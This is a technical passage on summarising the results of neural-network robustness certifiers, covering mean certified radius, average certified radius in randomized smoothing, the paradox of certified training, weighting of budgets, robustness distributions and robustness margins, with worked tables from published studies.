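An evaluator can summarise a certifier's results by the area under its certified curve without running an attack. This area equals the mean certified radius, and researchers have used it under several names. Some use it to compare certifiers on a fixed network, and others to compare networks under a fixed certifier. The second use has caused more trouble.

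### Why the area is a mean

Let $r_i$ be the certified radius of input $i$, and let $B$ be the largest budget in the range. An input counts towards the certified share $C(b)$ at every budget from 0 up to its radius and at none beyond it. Each of the $n$ inputs therefore adds its own radius, divided by $n$, to the area:

$$\int_0^B C(b)\, db \;=\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(r_i, B)$$

For whole-number budgets, a sum from 1 to $B$ replaces the integral. In the running example, certifier A's area of 3.4 is also the mean of its radii (2, 3, 3, 4 and 5).

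If misclassified inputs are given a certified radius of zero, the curve shows certified accuracy and its area is the average certified radius (ACR). Both versions of this area weight every budget in the range equally, as the uncertainty region does.

### Comparing certifiers on a fixed network

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* uses the area, which it calls CR-AUC, to measure the tightness of five convex relaxations. A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph of a ReLU unit with a simpler region that contains it, usually one with straight edges. The certifier then computes the worst case over that region, which is much easier than computing it for the real network. A region that includes many points off the graph gives a loose bound.

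Suppose a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. Interval arithmetic (IBP) allows any output from 0 to 3, which gives a rectangle of area 12. DeepZ encloses the graph between two parallel sloping lines, with an area of 3. CROWN keeps DeepZ's upper line but uses either zero or the input as the lower one, whichever gives the smaller area, which here is 2. The other two relaxations are hybrids. hBox uses the rectangle for units that could switch on or off within the budget, but tracks everything else exactly. CROWN-IBP (R) uses interval arithmetic for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound.

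The paper ran all five relaxations on one convolutional network for MNIST with ordinary training. It measured the certified share at 100 ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.07 and computed the area by the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. It then trained a new network of the same design with each relaxation and used the same relaxation to certify that network at a budget of 0.3.

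| Relaxation | CR-AUC, fixed network | Certified share at 0.3 after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The paper gives no unit for CR-AUC, but the values make sense as percentages multiplied by the budget. If so, a certifier that proved every image robust throughout the range would score 7, and the mean certified radius is about 0.034 for CROWN and 0.007 for IBP. With 100 budgets, the trapezoidal rule's error is at most about 0.035 on this scale, a tenth of the smallest gap in the table.

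An appendix repeats the measurement on eight networks that differ in dataset, architecture and training. On all eight, CROWN has the largest area, DeepZ the second largest and IBP the smallest. The paper concludes that the relative tightness is consistent, but CROWN-IBP (R) has a larger area than hBox on five networks and a smaller one on the other three. One of those three is a convolutional MNIST network with adversarial training at 0.3, where hBox scores 10.45 and CROWN-IBP (R) 8.85. CROWN's area ranges from under five times IBP's to fourteen times. One network is therefore enough to separate certifiers as different as CROWN and IBP, but not ones as close as CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox.

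Areas for different networks in that appendix aren't directly comparable. The budgets stop at 0.07 for networks with ordinary training, at 0.15 for those adversarially trained at 0.1, and at 0.4 for those adversarially trained at 0.3. CROWN's area of 22.75 on one network in the last group is larger than its 3.36 in the table partly because the range is almost six times as long.

CR-AUC compares certifiers as people run them, so it can still be needed when one relaxation is provably tighter than another. The paper mentions β-CROWN, which can certify more inputs in practice than Triangle, a provably tighter relaxation. The proof assumes that both relaxations start from the same bounds on the inner layers, but β-CROWN also improves those bounds as it runs.

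### Why the tightest relaxation can be the worst for training

The order in the table's second column is nearly the reverse of the order in the first, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. Someone who looked only at the first column might choose CROWN for training a robust network.

The comparison between hBox and IBP shows that the problem lies in training. hBox is provably tighter, so on any network it can certify every input that IBP can. It would therefore certify at least 86.8% of the images on the IBP-trained network. Training with hBox did not find weights this good and reached only 83.7%.

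*On the Paradox of Certified Training* attributes this to two properties of the bounds as the weights change. The first is discontinuity. For example, a network might compute ReLU($x + w$) + 1, where the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a weight. The true minimum is 1 for any $w$ between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 when $w$ is zero or negative. Once $w$ is positive, CROWN switches to its other lower line and the bound becomes $w$, so it drops from 1 to almost 0. Training follows the gradient of the bound, which is zero just before the drop and so doesn't steer the weights away from it.

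The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bounds become when the first layer's weights move in a straight line. The bounds are piecewise linear with IBP and hBox, and ratios of polynomials with DeepZ and CROWN. For a network with five layers of weights and up to 400 units per layer, the paper's formula gives these polynomials a worst-case degree of about 10¹². Functions of this kind can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

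IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither problem, but the five differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They averaged the training loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens out poor local optima. With ordinary training, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 91.23% and DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, reached 90.04%. With the better of their two smoothing methods, IBP fell to 90.46% and DeepPoly rose to 91.88%.

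With smoothing, the three tested relaxations rank in the same order by training results as by CR-AUC. This supports the explanation, although DeepPoly's best result is only 0.65 points above IBP's. CR-AUC on a fixed network therefore measures how much a relaxation can prove about that network, and it predicts training results only if the training method works well with that relaxation's bounds.

### The mean largest certified budget on graphs

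When the budget counts flipped features, the mean certified radius is the average number of flips up to which a node is certified robust. Zügner and Günnemann report this mean for four training methods, with the certifier fixed, alongside the share of nodes certified at 12 flips. CE is ordinary training with cross-entropy loss. RCE applies the same loss to the certifier's worst-case bounds. RH penalises a node only while its guaranteed margin is below a target, and RH-U also applies this penalty, with a lower target, to unlabelled nodes. The three robust methods all use a training budget of 12 flips.

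| Dataset | Measure | CE | RCE | RH | RH-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Mean largest budget | 6.77 | 18.62 | 15.51 | 18.48 |
| Citeseer | Certified at 12 | 17% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Cora-ML | Mean largest budget | 16.36 | 38.58 | 32.49 | 35.58 |
| Cora-ML | Certified at 12 | 54% | 77% | 74% | 91% |
| PubMed | Mean largest budget | 5.82 | 50.68 | 48.56 | 47.56 |
| PubMed | Certified at 12 | 15% | 62% | 62% | 63% |

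RCE has the highest mean on all three graphs, and RH-U has the highest share at 12. Some of these leads are tiny, such as RCE's 0.14-flip lead in the mean on Citeseer and RH-U's one-point lead in the share on PubMed. The two measures conflict most clearly on Cora-ML, where RCE's mean is 3 flips higher but its share at the budget both methods trained for is 14 points lower.

The two figures together show that at least some of RCE's extra area on Cora-ML comes from budgets above 12 flips. A certified curve never rises, so RH-U's curve is at least 91% at every budget up to 12, and its area over that range is at least 10.9. That leaves at most 24.7 for larger budgets. RCE's area up to 12 can't exceed 12, so at least 26.6 of its total comes from larger budgets.

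The loss functions probably explain this. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a node's margin grows, so RCE keeps strengthening nodes that are already safe. The hinge loss is zero once a node reaches its target, so training focuses on the nodes that haven't. Against an attacker limited to 12 flips, RH-U is the better choice on Cora-ML, and the extra flips in RCE's mean add no protection.

These means also include wrong predictions. On Cora-ML, the RH-U network classifies about 85% of the nodes correctly, but 91% have certificates. At least one node in twenty therefore has a proof that its wrong label won't change. An average certified radius (ACR) would count those nodes as zero.

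### The sampling count in randomized smoothing

The mean certified radius has been most influential in randomized smoothing, where it is called the average certified radius (ACR) and became a standard way to rank training methods. A smoothed classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the probability that the base classifier outputs the leading class under that noise.

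The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The base classifier that suffers most from this has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and the probability of its leading class falls from $p$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The guaranteed probability equals one half when $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no perturbation smaller than this $r$ can change the output of $g$. With σ = 1 and $p$ = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.5 at 1.28.

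The standard method gives a radius of zero when $p$ is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this is partly a result of simplification. The full formula uses the probabilities of both the leading class and the runner-up:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If the leading class has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the radius is about 0.36σ. The simpler formula remains popular because it needs a confidence bound on only one probability.

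That confidence bound depends on the sampling count $N$, the number of noisy copies the certifier classifies. Even if all $N$ copies get the same class, the lower bound on $p$ stays below 1. With an error rate α, it is at most $\alpha^{1/N}$, the value of $p$ at which $N$ identical results would occur with probability α. At the usual settings of $N$ = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, so no input can have a certified radius larger than about 3.8σ. With 200 samples and the same α, the limit is 1.83σ.

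Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Many applications will have to use fewer samples, which can change a ranking by ACR.

### The case against ACR

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using ACR. (They call the sampling count the "certification budget".) They begin with a theorem about a trivial classifier, which always predicts the most common class. Noise never changes its output, so $p$ is 1 and every input of that class gets the largest radius the sampling count allows. With $K$ classes, at least $1/K$ of the inputs belong to the most common one, and so

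$$\text{ACR} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{K}\, \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right)$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as $N$ increases. A useless classifier can therefore have an ACR as large as anyone likes.

The theorem matters little in practice if σ is fixed and the number of samples is realistic. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples per image has an ACR of 0.38. The best network of Sun and colleagues at that noise level has an ACR of 0.844, and the constant classifier would need more than 10¹⁷ samples per image to match it. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase the constant classifier's ACR, because its radii are proportional to σ. At σ = 2.5, its ACR is 0.95 with the same 100,000 samples. Comparing ACR across noise levels is therefore riskier than comparing it at a single noise level.

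A toy example shows how the number of samples can affect a ranking. The inputs are split evenly between two classes, and σ is 1. One classifier is constant, so it is right on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with $p$ = 0.9.

| Sampling count | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, $p$ = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

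The two classifiers swap order twice, though by small margins. Sun and colleagues report that the constant classifier stays ahead at all larger sample counts, where the gap becomes substantial. At 100,000 samples, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, while the other's can't exceed 1.28, the radius for $p$ = 0.9 with unlimited samples.

At 100,000 samples, the constant classifier's certified curve is flat at 50% out to a radius of 3.8, while the other classifier's stays at 100% until nearly 1.28 and then falls to zero. The constant classifier has the larger area only because the range includes radii far beyond 1.28. If the range stops at 1, the constant classifier's area is 0.5 at all four sampling counts, and the other classifier always has the larger area. Nurlanov and colleagues use a similar limit for unsmoothed networks. They cap every radius at a maximum budget chosen in advance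 and divide the mean radius by that budget, so a constant classifier could score at most 10% on ten equally common classes.

They also report the geometric mean of the mean radius and accuracy on unaltered inputs, which they call the ART score, so that the mean radius doesn't hide that accuracy. Dividing all the radii by a constant doesn't change the order of methods under this score, but choosing a different cut-off can, because the cut-off determines which radii are shortened.

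Sun and colleagues also object to how steeply the radius rises with $p$. It grows by about 2.5σ per unit of probability near $p$ = 0.5, and by more than 1,000σ near $p$ = 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another input, which turns a wrong answer into a fairly secure right one.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the attacker has to overcome the certified radius, not the probability. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the guarantee by more than 0.7σ and requires the network to eliminate nine tenths of its remaining errors under noise. Sun and colleagues note that their result doesn't mean such gains are easy. A stronger objection is that inputs with $p$ below one half add nothing to ACR under the standard formula, so a training method can ignore them without lowering its score.

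### ACR and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately gives up on hard images, to test whether doing so helps. It starts from Gaussian training, which adds noise to the training images. Partway through, it discards the images that the network usually misclassifies under noise, which leaves only 58% of the training images at σ = 1. It then trains more often on images with large certified radii, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify easy images.

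The table compares this method with Gaussian training and two published methods, MACER and CAT-RS, all at σ = 1. The right-hand columns give certified accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius.

| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
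| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

From the first row to the last, ACR rises from 0.534 to 0.844 while accuracy at radius 0 falls from 51.5% to 42.0%. Random variation in training does not explain the difference in ACR, since three runs of the new method with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.0003.

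Since ACR is an area, its rise of 0.310 can be split by radius. Applying the trapezoidal rule to the published values, which are 0.25 apart, gives a loss of about 0.02 between radius 0 and 0.5, where Gaussian training is better. The new method gains about 0.21 between 0.5 and 2.5, and another 0.12 beyond 2.5, the largest radius in the published table. This last gain is five times the loss at small radii, though the new network certifies at most 16.1% of the images at radii beyond 2.5.

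Which method has the larger area again depends on the range. If the range stops at 0.5, Gaussian training has the larger area, by 0.220 to 0.197. If it stops at 1.0, the two areas are almost equal, at 0.369 and 0.366, and beyond that the new method has the larger area.

However, a higher ACR doesn't always come with lower accuracy. Sun and colleagues also tested each part of their method separately. When they showed the network easy images more often at σ = 0.25, ACR rose from 0.486 to 0.512. Accuracy at radius 0 stayed at 81.3%, and certified accuracy improved at every other listed radius below the limit of 0.95. Focusing on easy images can therefore help throughout the curve, at least when the noise is mild.

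Papers proposing smoothing methods have often relied on the average certified radius (ACR) when claiming the best results to date. A literature survey found 13 papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed general smoothing methods and used the standard certification procedure. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

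Sun and colleagues still accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. At radius 2, certified accuracy rises from 6.0% with Gaussian training to 18.6% with MACER and 19.3% with CAT-RS. Someone who needs guarantees at that radius should prefer the newer methods, and choosing by ACR would have led to the same decision.

### Alternatives to the average

When the sampling count and error rate are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting, at each radius, the best certified accuracy that a training method achieves with any noise level. Their own method would then score 59.3% at radius 0.5 (with σ = 0.25), 38.9% at 1.0 (σ = 0.5) and 20.6% at 2.0 (σ = 1). These figures suit someone who picks a radius first and then trains for it. They can mislead someone who needs one network for a range of radii, because they come from three networks, and the one that scores 59.3% at radius 0.5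 has a certified accuracy of zero at 1.0.

When the sampling count may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of $p$ over the test set, measured with a large count such as 100,000 samples. For a given noise level, the radius depends only on $p$, so this distribution is the certified-accuracy curve with a relabelled horizontal axis. It is easier to convert to other settings, though it contains no new information about the network.

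Suppose a developer wants to certify a radius of 0.5 on a small device with σ = 1, 100 samples and an error rate of 1%. An input then needs $p$ of at least 0.81 to be certified. In the distribution for Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of the images reach that value, so this is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% at the usual settings. This estimate doesn't require running the network again. Reversing the calculation recovers the distribution from a published curve, as long as the number of samples was large.

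No general correction factor could replace this step. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that the accuracy lost by drawing fewer samples depends on the radius, the model and the dataset. It derives a general result only for the average loss over many radii.

By the distribution of $p$, one network counts as better than another only if it has at least as many inputs above each value of $p$ from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. At σ = 1, CAT-RS ranks above MACER, but neither Gaussian training nor the new method ranks above the other.

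### How researchers use the area in 2026

Mean radii remain in use for choosing settings. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* selects the noise level for each method by the highest mean certified radius. For its main table of certified accuracy, it chooses the level that maximises the area under that curve. (The paper also uses "ACR" for certified accuracy at one radius, so readers should check the definition before comparing its figures with others.)

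In the experiment on rotated digits, this procedure selects σ = 0.75 for the paper's best method, which certifies 95% of the samples at radii of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, then 54% at 0.20 and 5% at 0.25. The main competing method, at σ = 0.06, certifies 80%, 65%, 39%, 7% and 0% at the same radii. Choosing the noise by area doesn't undermine this comparison, because the paper reports results at all five radii and its method is ahead at each one. Another noise level could still work better for a developer who needs guarantees only at 0.05.

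*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example of that conflict. It uses 200 samples and reports the median certified radius alongside certified accuracy at two radii. The results for one combination of dataset and language model are as follows.

| σ | Median radius | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.456 | 76% | 71% |
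| 0.50 | 0.762 | 79% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 0.958 | 67% | 65% |

The median is highest at σ = 1, but certified accuracy at both radii is highest at σ = 0.5. On another dataset, the medians for the three noise levels are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826. These are the largest radii that can be certified with 200 samples, so at least half the inputs must have reached the limit. The median doubles each time σ doubles, so choosing σ by the median would mean choosing the most noise.

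Other recent papers report shares at several radii instead. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) lists the fraction of inputs with any positive radius and the fractions that are correct beyond several thresholds. Park and colleagues report certified accuracy at radius 0 together with the distribution of radii. On CIFAR-10, an earlier method that predicts radii without sampling certifies 72.79% of the images at radius 0, compared with 70.26% for Park and colleagues' method. But the earlier method places 67.58% of all test images just above the threshold, with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 16.10% for the newer method. At their noise level of 0.25, those images have certified radii below 0.17. Ranking the two methods at radius 0 would therefore favour the earlier one, even though most of its certified radii are very small. The mean radius would have helped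 to expose this weakness.

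## Choosing between certifiers whose curves cross

The mean certified radius and the uncertainty region both give every budget equal weight. If one certifier does better at small budgets and another at large ones, this weighting can decide the ranking. If the curves don't cross, no choice of weights can change the order, so it makes sense to check for a crossing first.

### Checking for dominance

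One certifier dominates another over a range of budgets if its certified share is at least as high at every budget in the range. Let $C_1(b)$ and $C_2(b)$ be the certified shares of two certifiers on the same model and inputs, and let $w(b)$ be the weight on budget $b$, which can be zero but not negative. The difference between the two weighted areas is

$$\sum_b w(b)\,\big(C_1(b) - C_2(b)\big)$$

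If the first certifier dominates, each term is the product of two non-negative numbers, so the sum can't be negative and the first certifier scores at least as well under every weighting. If both certifiers share one surviving curve, the same argument applies to their undecided shares.

Once the curves cross, neither certifier is guaranteed to score higher under every choice of weights. In the running example, putting all the weight on budget 2 favours A, and putting it all on budget 7 favours B. Moving a little weight to the other budgets doesn't change either result, because it can't outweigh the lead at the main budget.

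For a few pairs of certifiers, we can prove which is tighter without running an experiment. For example, hBox is provably tighter than IBP, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* sketches why. The two treat a ReLU unit differently only when its input is certain to be positive. In that case, IBP lets the output take any value in the unit's range, while hBox keeps the output equal to the input. The constraints in hBox are never looser, so it dominates IBP on every network.

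Most pairs have no such proof, and dominance on one dataset may not carry over to another. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results for smoothed networks at σ = 1, CAT-RS ties with Gaussian training at radius 0, with 43.6% certified accuracy, and is ahead at the seven other listed radii. On CIFAR-10, at the same noise level, the two methods' curves cross between radius 0.25 and 0.5. The ImageNet result is evidence of dominance only at the listed radii, which are 0.5 apart.

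A crossing can also result from sampling error. A bootstrap band around the difference between the curves shows where one certifier's lead is too large to attribute to chance. If the band includes zero at every budget where the second certifier is ahead, the data are compatible with the first being at least as good at every budget.

### Weighting the budgets

If the curves cross, the report should start with the budget at which they cross. In the running example, the lead passes from A to B at budget 4, and each certifier's largest lead is 40 percentage points. Someone who expects attackers to make at most four changes can choose A from these facts alone.

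Someone who has to cover the whole range needs weights. The weighted undecided share is

$$U_w = \sum_b w(b)\,\big(S(b) - C(b)\big), \qquad \sum_b w(b) = 1$$

where $S(b)$ is the surviving share. This is an expectation over the budgets an attacker might have. Suppose an attacker has budget $b$ with probability $w(b)$ and picks a test input at random. Then $U_w$ is the probability that the input is undecided at that attacker's budget. The table gives the result for four weightings of budgets 1 to 10.

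| Weight on budget $b$ | Undecided, A | Undecided, B |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to $b$ | 28.7% | 17.8% |
| equal | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| proportional to $1/b$ | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| proportional to $1/b^2$ | 4.6% | 24.9% |

With weights proportional to $1/b$, budget 1 gets 34% of the weight and budget 10 gets 3.4%. A then leaves about half as much undecided as B, although B leaves less undecided under equal weights. Budgets 1 to 4 account for 85% of B's weighted undecided total.

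The ranking under equal weights is fragile in this example. If the weights decrease linearly from budget 1 to budget 10, A has the smaller undecided share when the last weight is less than about 69% of the first. Reporting this break-even point is often more useful than defending one set of weights, because readers can judge which side of it their own weights fall on.

An evaluator may be willing to assume only that a larger budget never deserves more weight than a smaller one. Any such weighting is a mixture of flat weightings, each covering the budgets from 1 up to some endpoint. So if one certifier has the smaller unweighted area for every endpoint, it also has the smaller weighted share under every such weighting. Certifier A meets this condition over budgets 1 to 8, but not over 1 to 10.

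The weights should describe what attackers can do, which is hard to infer from past attacks. An attacker who could flip ten features may stop after two if two are enough, so recorded attacks will make attackers' budgets look smaller than they are. The formula also assumes the attacker picks inputs at random. If some inputs are more valuable targets, they need larger weights too.

When the budget is a distance, weighting budgets in proportion to $1/b$ is equivalent to measuring the area on a logarithmic axis. Such an axis has no zero, so the evaluator has to choose a smallest budget, and this choice affects the result. Halving the smallest budget adds as much weight as there is between any budget and its double.

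### The informative interval

Another approach, which needs no weights, is to state a limit on the undecided share and report the budgets at which the share does not exceed it. In this informative interval, a certifier and an attack together settle most cases.

The set of qualifying budgets may also have gaps. At a limit of 20%, A qualifies at budgets 1 to 3, 9 and 10, while B qualifies at 1 and 5 to 10. At a limit of 10%, A still qualifies at 1 to 3, but B qualifies only at 6 and 9. Counting the qualifying budgets therefore favours B at the 20% limit and A at the 10% limit.

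At budgets 9 and 10, A certifies nothing and qualifies only because the attack has broken four of the five inputs. A developer who needs guarantees should therefore look at the piece that starts at the smallest budget. For A, that piece ends at budget 3 under both limits. For B, it ends at 1 under the looser limit, and there is no such piece under the stricter one.

A limit can be too loose to separate certifiers. At a limit of 30%, for example, every budget that Zügner and Günnemann tested would qualify. Reporting the interval at two or three limits takes one extra line and shows how much the interval depends on the limit.

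### Robustness distributions

An evaluator can also keep the entire list of certified radii and analyse it as a distribution, without choosing a limit or a set of weights. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this to compare networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the certified radius, which they call the critical ε, using exact verifiers with a limit of one hour per query. Others can use their software package, VERONA.

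A cumulative plot of a robustness distribution shows, at each budget, the share of images whose radius is smaller than that budget. This is the certified curve upside down, so either plot shows whether one curve dominates another or the two cross. Among 12 MNIST networks, for example, relu_4_1024 was more robust than nn at every budget, but the curves for relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 crossed at a budget between 0.06 and 0.08.

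If the distributions had a standard shape, two or three parameters could replace the curve. Bosman and colleagues tested 12 networks, all with ordinary training, and found that the radii for 11 of them were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. They then retrained two of the network designs, each with two kinds of adversarial training, and a statistical test rejected the log-normal shape on the test images for all four resulting networks.

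Bosman and colleagues also measured each image's verification gap, the distance between the critical ε they could prove and the smallest budget at which they found a counterexample. The average gap over all images is the uncertainty region for a distance budget, although they use it to judge the quality of a distribution and not to rank certifiers. For the ordinary nn network, the average gap was 0.002, the width of one grid step, so the search located nearly every critical ε as precisely as the grid allowed. For one convolutional MNIST network with adversarial training, the average was 0.053.

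Bosman and colleagues' average leaves out images for which no query finished, which can change it greatly. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 62% of the test images had no result at any budget, and the average gap of 0.023 covers only the others. Counting the missing images as undecided over the full range, from 0 to 0.4, would raise the average to about 0.26. They excluded this network from further analysis because of the missing results. When comparing certifiers, we can't exclude such cases, because the images on which a certifier fails are part of its result.

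Bosman and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a network's proved radii with its counterexample distances. The test is based on the largest vertical distance between two distributions, which here is the largest share of images left undecided at any budget. With 100 images in each list, the usual 5% threshold is about 19 percentage points, so a network can pass the test with almost a fifth of its images undecided at some budget.

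The test also treats the two certifiers' lists as independent samples, although both come from the same images, and it doesn't show which certifier is better when the curves cross. In the running example, the largest distance between the curves is 40 points, and it occurs both at budget 2, where A leads, and at budget 6, where B leads.

When certifiers are compared on one fixed network, the true distribution of robustness radii is the same for all of them, so each certifier's radii show how much of that robustness it can prove. When a nearly exact verifier is used to compare networks, the distributions instead describe how robust each network is. A loose certifier may give many inputs a radius of zero, in which case its radii can't follow a log-normal distribution, because zero has no logarithm.

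### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin* (2025), reduce the distribution to one of its quantiles. The user first chooses a permitted error τ, such as 5%. (The paper writes σ, which elsewhere usually means the noise level in smoothing.) The robustness margin is the largest budget at which at least a fraction $1 - \tau$ of the correctly classified inputs are robust. Read off a certified curve, it is

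$$m_\tau = \max\{\, b : C(b) \ge 1 - \tau \,\}$$

A conventional comparison measures the share at a fixed budget, while the margin is the budget at a fixed share. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that practitioners already know how to set an acceptable error rate, whereas choosing a budget takes expertise in both the application and verification. This makes the margin convenient for a product with a stated quality threshold. But as they also note, the ranking can depend on τ just as it can depend on the budget. In the running example, A has the larger margin at τ = 20% (3 versus 1), but B has the larger margin at τ = 60% (6 versus 4).

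They give two ways to calculate a confidence interval. The first makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. It sorts the radii and uses the binomial distribution to pick two of them as the ends of the interval. With 200 images and τ = 5%, the 95% interval runs from the 5th smallest radius to the 17th smallest.

This method is unreliable on small samples. With 20 images, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the most fragile 5%, and then the smallest radius in the sample is larger than the true margin. That chance drops below 2.5% at 72 images. The second method assumes the radii follow a log-normal distribution and estimates the margin from the mean and spread of their logarithms, so every image helps to estimate the fragile end.

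Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three MNIST networks by repeatedly drawing samples of 10 to 850 radii. The first method needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks at τ = 5%, and the second needed about 100. With too few images, both usually gave overlapping intervals rather than identifying the wrong network. These sample sizes depend on how far apart the margins were in two pairs of networks, so comparing networks with closer margins will take more images. The second method's advantage also depends on the log-normal shape, which Bosman and colleagues did not find in most of their adversarially trained MNIST networks.

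The third pair shows how little of the curve the margin reflects. On the larger samples, relu_4_1024 and a network called net had equal 5% margins, even though relu_4_1024 had the largest average radius in the original study. Results can differ on a small sample. In Bosman and colleagues' results for the first 100 training images, net was robust on 100% of the correctly classified images at a budget of 0.012 and relu_4_1024 on 93%, so net's 5% margin was at least 0.012 and relu_4_1024's was smaller. At a budget of 0.04, however, relu_4_1024 was robust on 66% and net on 49%.

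Like robustness distributions, the margin was built for comparing networks. Kielhöfer and colleagues used only exact methods and left faster, looser certifiers to future work. One predictable problem is that the margin can fail to separate certifiers. On the citation graphs of Chen and colleagues, the highest certified share at one flip was 93.69%, so the 5% margin is zero for all four certifiers on all three graphs. A larger τ would separate them, but the margin would then no longer describe a rare failure.

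A certifier's margin is more informative alongside an attack, because applying the same definition to the surviving curve gives an upper limit on the model's true margin. In the running example, that limit is 4 at τ = 20%, so A narrows the true margin to between 3 and 4, while B narrows it only to between 1 and 4.

### Gains and losses on individual inputs

All the summaries so far pool the inputs. Even when one certifier's curve dominates another's, its radius can be smaller for some inputs. Suppose one certifier proves radii of 5 and 2 for two inputs, and another proves 1 and 4. The first certifier's curve is at least as high at every budget, because the curve depends only on the sorted radii (5 and 2 against 4 and 1). But switching from the second certifier to the first halves the certified radius on the second input, from 4 to 2.

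Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, argue that averages of this kind suit security poorly because an attacker may be interested in a single input. They compared three formulas for the certified radius in randomized smoothing. One is standard, one uses Rényi divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and their own draws on differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output can reveal about its input. All three start from the same noisy copies of each image, so any difference in radius comes from the formula. The table gives their results on ImageNet at σ = 1.

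| | Standard | Rényi | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median radius | 1.57 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Images with radius above 0.05 | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Images on which it gives the largest radius | 66% | 6% | 28% |

The formula with the lowest median gives the largest radius on more than a quarter of the images. Much of its advantage is on images where the leading class has a probability below one half, for which the standard formula gives no certificate. But Cullen and colleagues used the simplified version of the standard formula. The full version is tighter, so some, or perhaps all, of these gains would disappear against it. The table still shows how a median can hide losses.

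A scatter plot with one certifier's radius on each axis shows such losses. The diagonal separates inputs whose radius would grow after a switch from those whose radius would shrink. In the running example, switching from A to B would shrink the radius for three of the five inputs, even though the mean radius would rise.

Cullen and colleagues also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-input differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. For A and B, the ranks add up to 7 in favour of A and 8 in favour of B, which gives no reason to prefer either. The test is less informative in their paper, where one side of the comparison takes the largest of the three radii for each image, so its radius is never the smaller one.

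The losses may also be concentrated in one group of inputs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues studied MNIST classifiers and, in most cases, found significant differences between the robustness distributions of different classes. If a certifier is weak on one class, a pooled curve may show only a small dip. Splitting the curve by class requires no further runs, but each class's curve covers fewer inputs and so has a wider confidence band.

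### The headline number

Readers have good reason to want a single number, since an abstract has room for little more and an automatic search over many network designs needs a way to rank the candidates. When one certifier dominates, a single number does little harm, because every weighting of the budgets gives the same order or a tie. The number is then needed only to show the size of the lead.

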